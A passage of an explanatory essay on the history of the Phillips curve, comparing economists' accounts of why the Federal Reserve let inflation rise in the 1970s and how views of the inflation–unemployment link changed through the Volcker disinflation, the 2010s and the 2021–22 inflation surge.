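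If Burns was right, unemployment above the natural rate was pure waste. The administration chose a highly expansionary budget. In August 1971 it froze wages and prices for 90 days, and then it imposed mandatory controls. The Federal Reserve let the real interest rate (the interest rate minus expected inflation) fall substantially in early 1971 and kept it very low until early 1973.

By the mid-1970s, officials had returned to a more conventional view. In September 1974, with inflation in double digits, Burns said he "would not wish to see a prompt recovery in economic activity". Policy was tight well into the recession of 1973–75, and inflation fell afterwards.

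The pessimism returned under President Carter. In 1978 he wrote that inflation "cannot be cured by policies that slow growth and keep unemployment high". A year later he ruled out using a recession to reduce inflation, arguing that two recessions in the past decade had brought only limited relief. His administration proposed voluntary limits on wages and prices instead. G. William Miller, who succeeded Burns in March 1978, led a committee that worried about inflation but repeatedly waited for more evidence before raising interest rates. Romer and Romer (2024) find that policymakers in 1978 would accept only a mild slowdown and thought monetary policy could not reduce inflation on its own.

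To measure how loose policy had been, Romer and Romer first estimated how the Federal Reserve set interest rates from late 1979 to 2000, mostly under Volcker and his successor Alan Greenspan. They used the real federal funds rate, which is the overnight rate between banks that the Federal Reserve steers, minus expected inflation. In the long run, the Federal Reserve raised this real rate by about 1 point for each extra point of inflation and by about 0.8 points for each percent of output above trend. Romer and Romer calculated that if it had responded the same way from the end of 1965 to the autumn of 1979, real rates would have been about 4 points higher on average. The actual rate was below the calculated one in 55 of the 56 quarters. In the 1950s, the average difference was only 0.4 points.

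### A central bank that has the right model and does not use it

Sargent is sympathetic to this history but thinks it is too loose to test, because Romer and Romer describe officials forgetting and relearning without specifying how officials learn. In the explicit models of learning that Sargent and another economist, Heetaik Chung, built in the 1990s, a Federal Reserve using ordinary statistics would have stopped trying to exploit the Phillips curve by the early 1970s. Sargent also warns that anyone who picks quotations filters them through a theory. He quotes two unnamed professors who sound like early critics of the long-run tradeoff, then reveals that they are Samuelson and Solow, whose paper Romer and Romer blame for spreading belief in it. The warning is fair, though Romer and Romer also rely on forecasts and interest rates, which are harder to pick selectively.

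If the evidence was in by the early 1970s, the delay needs another explanation. Cogley and Sargent (2004), in *The Conquest of U.S. Inflation*, propose one in which the central bank learns quickly and still has good reason to wait. Their imaginary bank considers three versions of the Phillips curve:

- In the Samuelson–Solow version, inflation depends on unemployment and past inflation, and a long-run tradeoff is possible.
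- In the Solow–Tobin version, the coefficients on past inflation must sum to 1, so the tradeoff is only temporary. This is the form of the natural rate hypothesis that Solow and Tobin had tested.
- In the Lucas–Sargent version, unemployment responds only to inflation that people did not expect. Planned inflation has costs and no benefits, so the best plan is always zero.

The bank starts in 1960 with estimates based on the years 1948 to 1959. It gives the Samuelson–Solow version a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each, because economists had not yet invented them. Every quarter it receives the actual figures for American inflation and unemployment and re-estimates all three equations. It then updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

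new probability ∝ old probability × how likely the new data were under that version

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the bank rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Finally, the bank plans the inflation rate that minimises its expected loss, which is the average loss across the three versions, weighted by their probabilities. The loss depends on the squares of current and future unemployment and inflation.

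A starting probability of 0.01 does not hold a model back for long if the data consistently favor it. Suppose each quarter's data are twice as likely under Lucas–Sargent as under the other two models. After seven quarters, its weight has doubled seven times, from 0.01 to 1.28, while the other weights are still 0.98 and 0.01. Dividing 1.28 by the sum of the three weights gives Lucas–Sargent a probability of 56 percent. After fourteen quarters, its probability is over 99 percent.

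With the real data, the probability of the Samuelson–Solow model stayed near 1 throughout the 1960s, then collapsed in the early 1970s, when average inflation and average unemployment both rose. The probability of Lucas–Sargent, a version of the natural rate model in which zero inflation is best, reached about 0.5 in 1973 and almost 1 in 1975. Although the bank was then nearly certain of this model, it kept choosing high inflation.

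Policy lagged because of what the two older models implied about stopping inflation at once. The losses below are invented to show the logic. Suppose the natural rate model has a 98 percent probability and the two older models share the other 2 percent.

| Policy | Loss if the natural rate model is right | Loss if an older model is right | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep inflation high | 10 | 10 | 10 |
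| Reduce it gradually | 6 | 50 | 6.9 |
| Stop it at once | 0 | 1,000 | 20 |

The bank is 98 percent sure that the natural rate model is right, in which case stopping inflation at once is the best policy. But if the model is wrong, stopping at once produces a loss of 1,000. A 2 percent chance of that loss gives an expected loss of 20, the highest of the three policies, so the bank reduces inflation gradually instead. If new data lowered the estimated loss from 1,000 to 100, stopping at once would have an expected loss of 2 and become the best choice, even though the probabilities had not changed.

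In Cogley and Sargent's calculations, the possible loss was infinite. At their mid-1970s estimates, holding inflation at zero in one of the older versions would push unemployment further off course each quarter, multiplying the gap by up to about 1.2. The loss depends on the square of that gap, so it would grow by up to about 44 percent a quarter, while the bank discounts future losses by only about 1 percent a quarter. The total loss is therefore infinite, and it stays infinite when weighted by even a tiny probability. As a result, the bank planned mainly to avoid disaster in models it had almost rejected. At the end of 1975, its best plan was to lower inflation from 7.75 to 6.25 percent over two years.

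Whether disinflation looked ruinous depended heavily on whether economists used unemployment to explain inflation or inflation to explain unemployment. By the early 1970s the two were almost uncorrelated. Suppose both vary equally and their correlation is −0.1. An economist who uses unemployment to explain inflation finds that an extra point of unemployment lowers inflation by 0.1 points, so removing 1 point of inflation takes 10 extra points of unemployment. Another economist with the same data uses inflation to explain unemployment, and finds that removing 1 point of inflation raises unemployment by only 0.1 points. In Cogley and Sargent's estimates for the 1970s, the sacrifice ratio in the Samuelson–Solow and Solow–Tobin versions was between about a quarter and three-fifths of a year's output per point of inflation, but it was close to zero when the regressions used inflation to explain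 unemployment.

Cogley and Sargent have shown that a sensible central bank could change its view of the economy without changing its policy, but it is less clear that the Federal Reserve was such a bank. Leading policy economists of the late 1970s did not treat models that predicted large output losses from lowering inflation as remote possibilities. In 1978, Arthur Okun averaged several of these models and estimated that lowering inflation by 1 point would lose about 10 percent of a year's output. He and his colleagues considered such estimates mainstream. Officials who believed them would also have waited, with no need to guard against an unlikely model.

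The calculations also fit the actual history only roughly. The bank's planned inflation is often higher than actual inflation, and in 1975 it jumps to a level that Cogley and Sargent compare to Britain's peak of 32 percent. The model explains the delay in ending high inflation better than it explains why the delay ended. In at least one of the older versions, stopping inflation at once remains ruinous until 1985, but Volcker had already brought inflation down to about 3 percent by 1983.

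### Figures that were wrong at the time

Romer and Romer measured trend output with data running to 2000, which nobody had in 1972. Orphanides (2002), in *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, asked what a good policy rule would have implied with the figures available at the time. He used the rule that John Taylor proposed in 1993:

interest rate = 2 + inflation + ½ × (inflation − 2) + ½ × output gap

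The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds the economy's estimated potential, and it is negative when there is slack. With inflation at 6 percent and a gap of zero, the rule gives an interest rate of 10 percent. If officials believe the gap is −10 percent, the rule gives 5 percent, which is below inflation.

Errors of this size did occur. For each quarter from late 1968 to late 1979, Orphanides recalculated the Taylor rule using figures the government had published by then. In 1969 the official output gap showed about 2 points more slack than current estimates do, and by 1975 the difference was more than 10 points. The government first reported a gap of about 15 percent for the spring of 1975, then revised it to 10 percent in 1977 and closer to 8 percent by 1979. With revised data, the rule gives much higher interest rates than the Federal Reserve set in the 1970s, but with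 the original data it gives rates surprisingly close to the actual ones.

Officials' main mistake was overestimating how fast potential output was growing. In 1970 they assumed a rate of 4.3 percent a year, which seemed reasonable because actual growth had averaged 4.2 percent over the previous two decades. From 1970 to 1998 growth averaged 2.8 percent. Productivity growth had begun to slow in the late 1960s, but officials lowered their estimate only in steps, to 4 percent in 1974 and 3 percent in 1979. The output figures were also too low after both recessions, which may account for as much as 5 points of the error in 1975.

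A lasting error of this kind leads to lasting inflation. When inflation is steady and the real interest rate is at its normal level of 2 percent, the interest rate equals 2 plus inflation. The last two terms of the Taylor rule must then cancel out, which gives

inflation = 2 − believed output gap

If officials believe output is 6 percent below its potential when it is actually at potential, inflation settles at 8 percent instead of 2 percent. Economists at the time estimated that each extra percentage point of unemployment meant 3 percent less output, so underestimating the natural rate of unemployment by 2 points was enough to cause an error of this size.

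Federal Reserve officials also cited the gap figures when making decisions. At its August 1970 meeting, with inflation still above 4 percent, the policy committee at one point split six to six on whether to ease further, before deciding to ease. One governor had argued for easing because forecasts implied a gap of 5.5 to 6 percent by the following spring.

This weakens the claim that Volcker or Greenspan would have set real rates 4 points higher. By Romer and Romer's estimates, a 5 percent error in measured output would lower the real rate by about 4 points. Their 4-point figure shows how far policy was from what hindsight recommends, and it probably overstates how much higher a later chairman would have set rates with the data of 1972. Orphanides had already argued in *The Quest for Prosperity Without Inflation* (2000) that economists had "greatly exaggerated" the differences between policy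 in the 1970s and later. *Taylor Rules and the Great Inflation* (Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell, 2009) points out that if he is right, the Taylor rule is a doubtful guide for central banks now.

Christina Romer (2005), in *Commentary*, argues that the errors came from officials' beliefs about the economy rather than from technical accidents. In her account, officials chose a 4 percent unemployment benchmark because they believed in a permanent tradeoff, and they could keep it while inflation rose because they had decided that slack did not affect inflation. Her argument has some merit, but Orphanides has good evidence that the official estimates were not unusual. Research on potential output from 1964 to 1974 produced figures close to the official ones or even higher, and private forecasts were also fairly close. Burns did suggest in June 1972 that 4.5 percent unemployment was a more realistic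 benchmark than the staff's 3.8, but the correction needed was probably more than twice as large.

A harder problem for Orphanides is that an official who follows the Taylor rule expects slack to reduce inflation, whereas Burns said in 1971 that it would not, and Carter said much the same in 1979. Mistaken gap figures can explain why officials thought they had plenty of slack, but not why they came to think slack would not reduce inflation.

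### From too much optimism to too much pessimism

*Why Inflation Rose and Fell* (Primiceri 2005) connects the two beliefs. In its model, policymakers know the form of the Phillips curve but have to estimate the natural rate, the persistence of inflation and the effect of slack on it, and they update all three estimates as data arrive.

In the early 1960s, policymakers underestimate the natural rate and therefore stimulate the economy too much. They also estimate from postwar data that the coefficients on past inflation sum to only about 0.5, which is much the same mistake as the early low estimates of c. They therefore expect half of any rise in inflation to disappear soon without intervention, and see little reason to fight it. As inflation keeps rising, they eventually learn that it persists.

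When Primiceri's policymakers finally push unemployment above what they believe is the natural rate, inflation does not fall, because unemployment is still not above the true natural rate, as in the example with 4, 5 and 6 percent. They respond by lowering their estimate of slack's effect on inflation towards zero. Inflation now looks serious, but reducing it seems to require too much unemployment, so they wait again. They act only after a run of new shocks has moved the estimate back up. By then they know that inflation persists, so even a small increase in the estimate makes a strong response worthwhile. Primiceri uses this sequence to explain why inflation rose for almost twenty years and then fell within a few.

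He tested the account by simulating the economy 3,000 times from the beliefs of 1960, with different random shocks each time. In the typical run, inflation rises for a long time and falls quickly, and unemployment peaks after inflation, as it did in the United States. When policymakers know everything about the curve except the natural rate, inflation rises much less. If the rest of his model is about right, this is strong evidence that underestimating the natural rate doesn't explain the whole episode.

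He also found no clear sign that policymakers' aims changed in 1979. When he allowed the inflation target and the weight on unemployment to differ before and after that date, he could not reject the simpler model in which neither changed. But the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large change, so this is weak evidence that Volcker's arrival did not matter.

Primiceri models presidents, their economic councils and the four Federal Reserve chairmen before Greenspan as a single policymaker who gradually revises his estimates as data arrive. His account has only one phase of pessimism about whether slack would lower inflation. In the records that Romer and Romer collected, this pessimism took hold in 1971, faded by 1974 and returned in 1978, when new people were in charge. Primiceri still shows that Burns's conclusion was a reasonable inference from the low natural rate he had started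 with, and Romer praises the account on this point.

### A cause that money could not cure

A different explanation is that officials did not think inflation was a monetary problem. *The Great Inflation of the Seventies* (Nelson 2005) calls this the monetary policy neglect hypothesis. Officials who blamed inflation on unions, monopolies or bad harvests would see direct control of wages and prices as the remedy. *How Did It Happen?* (Nelson 2022) describes a doctrine in which restraining demand was both ineffective and unnecessary for controlling inflation. *The Great Inflation in the United States and the United Kingdom* (DiCecio and Nelson 2009) argues that this approach was influential in Britain before the United States adopted it.

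Nelson asks that any explanation match what policymakers said at the time and work for countries besides the United States. These tests are useful because a theory built around one American chairman or one set of American statistics has trouble explaining the inflation that had reached all the major industrial countries by 1970. Burns's remarks about unions in 1971 fit the hypothesis well, as does the turn to wage and price controls.

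The mid-1970s fit this explanation less well. In the 1975 Report, the Council attributed the inflation since the mid-1960s mainly to monetary and fiscal policy, and treated failed harvests and oil as secondary. In 1978, the Council gave food and fuel the dominant role. So American officials held the nonmonetary view for part of the decade, dropped it, and took it up again. Romer agrees with Nelson that pessimism about monetary restraint was crucial, but she regards the talk of special causes as a symptom. Officials who thought unemployment was still above the natural rate could not blame excess demand, so they had to find another cause. She argues that officials who believed in monetary restraint would have used it even if oil or unions had started the inflation.

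### Nixon and Burns

Perhaps Burns knew better but gave in to political pressure. Nixon wanted a strong economy before the November 1972 election and pressed Burns for easier money. In a 1979 lecture, after leaving office, Burns said that the Federal Reserve could have stopped the inflation but that politics had prevented it. Allan Meltzer, a historian of the Federal Reserve, accepts this and thinks politics was the main cause of the inflation.

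Romer, replying to Meltzer, suspects "wishful revisionism" in the lecture. She finds no conflict in the minutes of the early 1970s between what Burns wanted and what he recommended. He argued forcefully for expansion, saying that monetary restraint was useless, an argument he had made many times before becoming chairman. She also argues that if Federal Reserve officials had known their policy was inflationary, the staff's internal forecasts should have been roughly right. In Burns's early years, however, inflation was often 4 percentage points or more above what the staff had forecast two quarters earlier.

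Burns's earlier statements are the best evidence, because he made them before Nixon could put pressure on him as chairman. The minutes are weaker evidence, since a chairman yielding to the president would be unlikely to admit it to his committee and would give an economic reason instead. The forecasts show what the staff believed, but Burns could have privately disagreed. Nixon's pressure may well have made policy looser in 1971 and 1972, but Burns's own views would also have led him toward looser policy, and it is hard to say how much the pressure added. The pressure cannot explain policy in the rest of the decade, because Nixon resigned in August 1974.

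Politics looks more important in the late 1960s. Burns's predecessor, William McChesney Martin, never accepted that inflation could permanently raise employment, yet he did little to stop inflation from rising. Romer thinks Meltzer has shown that Martin deferred to the White House. She adds that Martin was reluctant to press his own views when the administration, much of the staff and several committee members disagreed.

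Some economists think Burns understood the natural rate but was caught in an "expectations trap", in which workers and firms expect high inflation and set wages and prices to match. The central bank can then either allow the inflation or cause a recession. At each meeting, allowing it looks less painful, so the bank does, and the inflation people expected occurs. Sargent thinks Romer and Romer should have considered this possibility. Primiceri objects to the broader group of theories in which central banks inflate because they cannot commit not to. He argues that the inflation these theories imply seems too small, and that it is unclear what changed in the Federal Reserve's institutional position around 1980 that would have let it escape.

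### Which explanations can be true together?

Underestimating the natural rate can lead officials to underestimate the effect of slack. Orphanides explains why the first error lasted, and Primiceri explains how it could have led officials to Burns's view. Nelson's hypothesis overlaps with that view and helps explain why so many officials in Britain and the United States found it believable.

Other explanations conflict. If Orphanides is right that the policy framework was sound and the figures were bad, then Romer and Romer are wrong that officials were using a seriously flawed model. The evidence favours Orphanides for August 1970, when the committee eased in response to an output gap that did not exist, and Romer and Romer for 1971 and 1978, when officials rejected monetary restraint as a cure for inflation. In Cogley and Sargent's model, the central bank believes the natural rate model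 but fears being wrong, while Okun and most of the advisers around him were convinced that disinflation would be very costly. The two accounts lead to the same policy in 1975, but they differ on what would have changed it. In Cogley and Sargent's account, more evidence for the natural rate would not have changed the policy, because the bank needed evidence that disinflation would not cause a depression.

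Sincere belief and political pressure are rival explanations of any single decision, but both can help explain the period as a whole, since Martin may have deferred to a president and Burns may have believed what he said. Policymakers' beliefs about how much harm reducing inflation would do are also hard to separate from their willingness to accept that harm. Romer and Romer (2024) compare attempts to reduce inflation and find that it fell and stayed down after 1958 and after 1979–81, when policymakers were strongly committed, but soon rebounded after 1968 and 1978, when they were not. Officials who think economic slack won't reduce inflation are unlikely to commit to creating it, so this pattern is consistent with a change in beliefs as well as a change in resolve.

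None of the explanations accounts well for 1977. The Federal Reserve's forecasts had been nearly unbiased for two years and were consistent with a natural rate of unemployment of about 8 percent. Burns had told Congress in 1974 that the country would have to rely mainly on managing demand to restore stable prices. Inflation had fallen far from its peak. Yet Burns then led a rapid monetary expansion. Romer calls it "Burns's puzzling last hurrah", and the records contain remarkably little justification for it.

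## Has the model that replaced it held up?

By the time Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in August 1979, American economists had two replacements for the old Phillips curve, one built on slow-moving prices and supply shocks, the other on rational expectations. Neither allows a long-run tradeoff between inflation and unemployment, but they differ over how much unemployment it takes to bring inflation down. Gordon says economists split into two camps in 1975 and largely ignored each other afterward. He built the supply-shock model himself and thinks American data favor it, so his account needs checking against what each side forecast.

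### Inertia and supply shocks

Gordon calls his version the triangle model because it has three parts:

inflation = past inflation + demand + supply shocks

The model measures demand by unemployment relative to the natural rate. The supply term covers changes in the relative prices of food, energy and imports, along with price controls and shifts in productivity growth. It is zero when none of these is happening. This lets the model fit both the boom of the 1960s and the stagflation of 1975.

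Edmund Phelps and Gordon separately worked out why a central bank has no good response to an oil shock. Energy's share of American spending tripled between 1972 and 1981. For everyone to keep their jobs, total spending has to grow faster than wages, because oil takes a larger share of it. If wages are rigid, the central bank can allow the extra spending and risk an inflationary spiral, or prevent it and accept unemployment.

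In this model, past inflation affects current inflation even if everyone forecasts perfectly, because contracts are long and firms are slow to pass on costs. Inflation therefore falls only when there is slack in the economy. As a rule of thumb, each point of unemployment above the natural rate lowers inflation by half a point a year. Reducing inflation from 10 to 4 percent would then require 12 point-years of extra unemployment, such as unemployment 3 points above the natural rate for four years.

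### The claim that disinflation could be almost free

Robert Lucas and his followers reached a very different conclusion, which Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace set out formally in 1975. In their model, unemployment leaves the natural rate only when inflation differs from what people expected:

unemployment = natural rate − k × (inflation − expected inflation)

Here k is a positive number. Suppose the central bank adds 2 points of inflation after every year of high unemployment. People who know this expect the extra 2 points, so the difference in brackets does not change and neither does unemployment. Only unpredictable policy affects unemployment. Economists call this the policy ineffectiveness proposition.

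The same logic applies to disinflation. If the central bank announces that inflation will be 4 percent instead of 10, and everyone believes it, actual and expected inflation fall together, nobody loses a job, and the 12 point-years become zero.

Much depends on whether everyone believes the announcement. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that a government free to reconsider its policy every year ends up with more inflation than one bound by a rule, so an announcement alone may not be enough to convince people. But Gordon accepts that expectations can jump when policy clearly changes, and he cites Sargent's 1982 study of how four very large inflations ended.

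The proposition also assumes that wages and prices can change at once. Stanley Fischer in 1977 and John Taylor in 1980 kept rational expectations but added wage contracts to their models. A union that signed for 10 percent raises last year is still bound by that contract when the central bank announces 4 percent inflation, even if its members trust the announcement. This was awkward for Lucas's side because Fischer and Taylor accepted their view of how people forecast and still found that monetary policy had real effects.

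The early evidence also weighed against the strong claim. Robert Barro found in 1977 that predictable changes in money growth were unrelated to output, but he could not show that prices responded promptly and fully, as the theory also requires. In 1982 Frederic Mishkin and Gordon each found that predictable changes did affect output in the short run. Lucas later conceded that "monetary shocks just aren't that important," in a remark Gordon quotes.

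### The Volcker disinflation

On 6 October 1979 Volcker announced that the Federal Reserve would control the growth of bank reserves and let interest rates move as much as that required. Rates rose above 19 percent. The table uses the same yearly Bureau of Labor Statistics series as the opening section.

| Year | Inflation (%) | Unemployment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 11.3 | 5.8 |
| 1980 | 13.5 | 7.1 |
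| 1981 | 10.3 | 7.6 |
| 1982 | 6.2 | 9.7 |
| 1983 | 3.2 | 9.6 |
| 1984 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| 1985 | 3.6 | 7.2 |

These figures give a rough sacrifice ratio, the output lost per point of inflation removed. If the natural rate was 6 percent, unemployment exceeded it by a total of 11.5 point-years from 1980 to 1984. Economists at the time estimated that each extra point of unemployment for a year reduced that year's output by about 3 percent, so the total loss was about 34.5 percent of a year's output. Inflation fell by 9.2 points, from 13.5 to 4.3 percent, which gives a ratio of 3.75. If the natural rate was 7 percent, the ratio falls to about 2.1.

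Gordon puts the actual ratio at 3.5 to 4.5. Some forecasts from 1980 and 1981 were as high as 10, which was also Arthur Okun's average in 1978, while believers in a fully credible disinflation expected a ratio near zero. Gordon and Stephen King, writing in the middle of the episode, forecast 3.0 to 3.5. *The Phillips Curve Now and Then* (Gordon 1990) counts this as an accurate prediction made in advance. It was slightly too low, but much closer than either extreme. Other studies have put the ratio close to what economists expected in the late 1970s, which is hard to reconcile with Gordon's numbers unless those studies assumed a much lower natural rate or counted less of the fall in inflation as lasting.

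Gordon explains the surprisingly low cost mainly by favorable supply shocks. The relative price of energy fell from 1981 to 1986, and the dollar rose from 1980 to 1985, which made imports cheaper. Tight money caused some of this, since high interest rates attract foreign investors and push up the dollar. He also grants that people thought the Federal Reserve had changed after 1979, and that this belief probably helped.

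Defenders of the strong claim can reply, with some justification, that people did not believe the announced policy. In 1984, when inflation was about 4 percent, investors still demanded more than 12 percent a year to lend to the US government for ten years. But if a central bank can raise interest rates above 19 percent, cause the worst unemployment since the 1930s and still not be believed, a government cannot plan on lowering inflation without raising unemployment.

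Money-growth targets did not last. Friedman's rule requires a steady relation between money and spending:

money × velocity = prices × output

Velocity is the number of times a year the average dollar is spent. When banks began paying interest on checking accounts, households moved savings into them, and velocity fell. If velocity falls 5 percent, 5 percent more money produces no extra spending. The Federal Reserve stopped giving much weight to M1, its narrow measure of money, in October 1982 and stopped setting targets for it in 1987. In 1993 its chairman, Alan Greenspan, told Congress that a broader measure had become unreliable too. Central banks dropped Friedman's rule for money growth but kept his idea of a natural rate of unemployment.

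### A model that needs adjusting

The triangle model had another success in the late 1980s. Its estimate of the natural rate implied that inflation would rise slowly once unemployment fell below 6 percent, as it did from 1987.

By 1994 and 1995 the replacement model was forecasting too much inflation, because Gordon had assumed that the natural rate of unemployment changed only with the makeup of the labour force. He then switched to a natural rate that he re-estimated as inflation data came in, and this rate drifted down after 1990. Gordon admits that this explained the low inflation only "in a mechanical way". He later added better explanations, including cheaper energy and imports and faster productivity growth from 1996 to 1999.

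William Niskanen, a former adviser to President Reagan, complained in 2002 that a curve is empty if economists have to explain most of the variation in the data by shifts in it. A Cato Institute article that quotes him adds that neither unemployment nor inflation causes the other, because changes in total spending cause both. The complaint about shifts is more serious, because an economist who can move the natural rate and add supply shocks can fit almost any history afterwards. Forecasts made beforehand, such as Gordon and King's, therefore deserve much more weight than a good fit.

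The rational expectations branch changed as well. Its later form, the New Keynesian Phillips curve, keeps forward-looking expectations but assumes that firms change prices only occasionally. Inflation today depends on expected future inflation and slack, but not on past inflation. Gordon tested it against his own model on American data and found that it did far worse, partly because it has no explicit supply shocks and so cannot explain why inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s. Although he was judging a competitor to his own model, the New Keynesian curve does omit those shocks.

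### The deflation that did not come

Unemployment averaged 9.6 percent in 2010, the same as in 1983. If the natural rate was 5 percent, the yearly gaps between unemployment and the natural rate from 2009 to 2013 add up to about 18 percentage points. By the same half-point rule as before, inflation should have fallen by about 9 points, from 2 percent to about minus 7 percent, but it was 1.5 percent in 2013.

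Anchored expectations are the most popular explanation. After two decades of low inflation, people expected about 2 percent regardless of the previous year's inflation. The equation becomes inflation = 2 + d, so slack lowers inflation once instead of pushing it lower every year. This does not bring back the long-run tradeoff, because the expectations coefficient c can still be 1, and people stop expecting 2 percent if the central bank stops delivering it.

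But anchoring alone does not fully explain inflation in 2010. With unemployment 4.6 points above the natural rate, the half-point rule still gives inflation of −0.3 percent, while consumer prices excluding food and energy rose by about 1 percent. If each point of unemployment lowers inflation by only 0.2 points, the equation gives 1.1 percent. Many economists therefore concluded that the curve had also become flatter, meaning that inflation responds less to slack. Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell said in 2018 that the connection had weakened but was still meaningful for policy.

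A third explanation preserves the old slope. People who have been out of work for more than six months may do little to hold down wages, because employers rarely consider them. In *The Phillips Curve is Alive and Well*, Gordon (2013) gave more weight to short-term unemployment, estimated his model on data up to 1996, and used it to predict the next sixteen years of inflation without updating it with actual inflation along the way. Its prediction for early 2013 was within half a percentage point of actual inflation. He also concluded that the natural rate of unemployment had risen from 4.8 to 6.5 percent since 2007.

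That explanation fit the next few years poorly. Under it, the natural rate should have come back down as the long-term unemployed found work, but unemployment fell below even 4.8 percent and averaged 3.7 percent in 2019, while inflation stayed near 2 percent. By 2018 Gordon accepted that the curve had flattened over the previous decade. He left open whether continued low unemployment would add a small, fixed amount to inflation or make it accelerate.

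The Federal Reserve revised its strategy on this basis in August 2020. In *Monetary Policy and the Fed's Framework Review*, Powell (2025) recalls that officials assumed low inflation, interest rates often close to zero and "a very flat Phillips curve". They announced that after a long period of inflation below 2 percent, they would aim for inflation moderately above that level. They would also respond to "shortfalls" of employment from its maximum instead of "deviations" in either direction, so that low unemployment by itself would not be a reason to raise interest rates. Officials had underestimated the natural rate in the 1970s and overestimated it in the 2010s, so it was reasonable to trust the estimates less.

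### "Transitory"

Congress passed $2.2 trillion of pandemic relief in March 2020, about $900 billion in December and $1.9 trillion in March 2021. Economists argued over whether this would cause inflation. Optimists said the curve was flat and expectations were anchored. Pessimists, including Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, and Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, thought so much spending could steepen the curve and unsettle expectations. Federal Reserve officials barely changed their inflation forecasts between September 2020 and June 2021.

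Twelve-month consumer price inflation rose from 2.6 percent in March 2021 to 7.0 percent in December. In April the Federal Reserve's policy committee attributed higher inflation largely to "transitory factors". On 30 November Powell told Congress it was time to retire the word "transitory". The Fed first raised interest rates on 16 March 2022, and over sixteen months it raised them by a total of 5.25 percentage points. Inflation peaked at 9.1 percent in June 2022 and was down to 3.0 percent a year later.

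Blanchard then worked with Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman, to find out where the inflation had come from. In *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (2023), they used four equations. In the first, wages depend on expected prices and on how tight the labour market is, measured by job vacancies per unemployed worker. In the second, prices depend on wages and on shocks to energy, food and scarce goods. The other two describe how people form short-run and long-run expectations of inflation.

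Most of the surge came from shocks that raised prices for a given level of wages. Commodity prices jumped. Households also shifted their spending towards durable goods, whose share rose from about 10 to 13 percent, just as factories ran short of parts. American car production fell from an annual rate of 11.7 million in July 2020 to under 9 million by the autumn of 2021, and car prices rose sharply. Tight labour markets added little at first, but their effect lasts longer because a labour shortage pushes wages up every quarter until it ends. An oil shock raises the price level and then stops adding to inflation, unless expectations drift up or workers win raises to catch up with prices. Bernanke and Blanchard found no sign of such raises.

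Bernanke and Blanchard's wage equation passed a fair test. They estimated it on data from 1990 to 2019, and it predicted wages from 2020 to early 2023 reasonably well. The close fit of their price equation is less impressive, because they estimated it on data that included the pandemic. They also chose their measure of shortages, Google searches for the word "shortage", after trying several others that explained less. A shock to prices at given wages can also come from demand rather than supply. Bernanke and Blanchard think strong demand, including demand from the relief packages, drove up many commodity prices early on.

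Ten other central banks applied the model to their own economies, and Bernanke and Blanchard (2024) summarised the results. The main result, as quoted in Axios' *Top economists give clues on what's next for global inflation* (2024), was that tight labour markets "played almost no role in the inflation takeoff".

The pessimists had been right that inflation was coming, but many economists then overestimated how much unemployment it would take to end it. In June 2022 Summers said it would take five years of 6 percent unemployment, two years of 7.5 percent or one year of 10 percent. Each of these adds up to 5 point-years of unemployment above a natural rate of 5 percent, so he was using the same arithmetic that had worked tolerably well for the Volcker years. In December 2022 Federal Reserve officials expected unemployment of 4.6 percent at the end of 2023. Unemployment was 3.6 percent in June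 2022, when inflation peaked, and the same a year later, when inflation had fallen by 6 points.

Part of the reason is that the price shocks faded and employers cut vacancies instead of jobs. Michaillat and Saez build a theory around the cut in vacancies in *Beveridgean Phillips Curve* (2024, revised September 2026). They define the efficient unemployment rate as the square root of the product of the unemployment and vacancy rates. With 4 percent unemployment and 6.25 percent vacancies, the efficient rate is 5 percent, so the labour market is too tight. Their curve is steep in a tight market and flat in a slack one, so when the market is tight, inflation can fall a long way with little extra unemployment. Bernanke and Blanchard found that a straight line was enough to explain wages. Both versions allow such a fall from a very tight market, so the events of 2022 and 2023 don't show which is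 right.

Bernanke and Blanchard had also warned in June 2023 that the Federal Reserve still needed to slow the economy. By August 2024, unemployment had risen by almost a percentage point and inflation had moved closer to 2 percent. The rise in unemployment was harmful, but far smaller than Summers had expected.

### How long did each correction take?

The answer depends on when an episode is taken to begin and end. In the table, an episode starts when inflation departs from what officials expected or wanted. Recognition comes when they give up the belief that had let them wait, and the response is the first lasting policy change.

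| Start | Recognition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| January 1965: the Great Inflation begins | Late 1968: the policy committee discusses expected inflation (4 years) | October 1979: Volcker's new policy (almost 15 years) |
| 2009: inflation holds up despite high unemployment | 2018: Powell says the link has weakened (about 9 years) | August 2020: new strategy (about 11 years) |
| March 2021: inflation passes 2 percent | November 2021: Powell drops "transitory" (8 months) | March 2022: first rate increase (12 months) |

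The Federal Reserve tightened in 1969, and if that counts as the response, the delay was under five years, though inflation soon came back. The slow reaction after 2009 did less harm, because inflation a little below target hurts few people, and outside economists had noticed the missing deflation well before 2018. The jump in 2021 was also much larger and faster than the gradual rise of the late 1960s, which made it harder for officials to explain away. Even with those allowances, a delay of one year is a big improvement on nearly fifteen.

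### The reviews

The Bank of England had also failed to foresee the inflation, and in July 2023 its governing body asked Bernanke to review how it makes forecasts. The Bank published his review on 12 April 2024 and committed to acting on all 12 recommendations (Bank of England, 2024). Bernanke wanted better data systems and models, and a process to help staff learn from past errors. According to Republic World's *Bernanke partly mends cracks in BoE's crystal ball* (2024), he also urged the Bank to stop relying on market expectations of future interest rates and to consider alternative scenarios.

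Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* blames the Bank's forecasting error partly on too much faith in anchored expectations, and argues that the review left out important issues. Aikman and Barwell's *The Bernanke Review* introduces a collection of responses, in which the economist Robert Wood calls the review "a huge missed opportunity".

The Federal Reserve reviewed its strategy in 2025, as it had planned to do about every five years. The staff papers, listed in Reeve (2025), include a study of the staff's inflation forecast errors since 2019. The new statement, dated 22 August 2025, drops the plan to make up for low inflation, the emphasis on interest rates near zero and the word "shortfalls". It keeps the idea behind that word, that employment may sometimes exceed current estimates of its maximum without endangering stable prices. Employ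 America's *2025 Framework Update Reaction* (2025) defends the old wording, which it credits with helping the rapid recovery from the 2020 recession.

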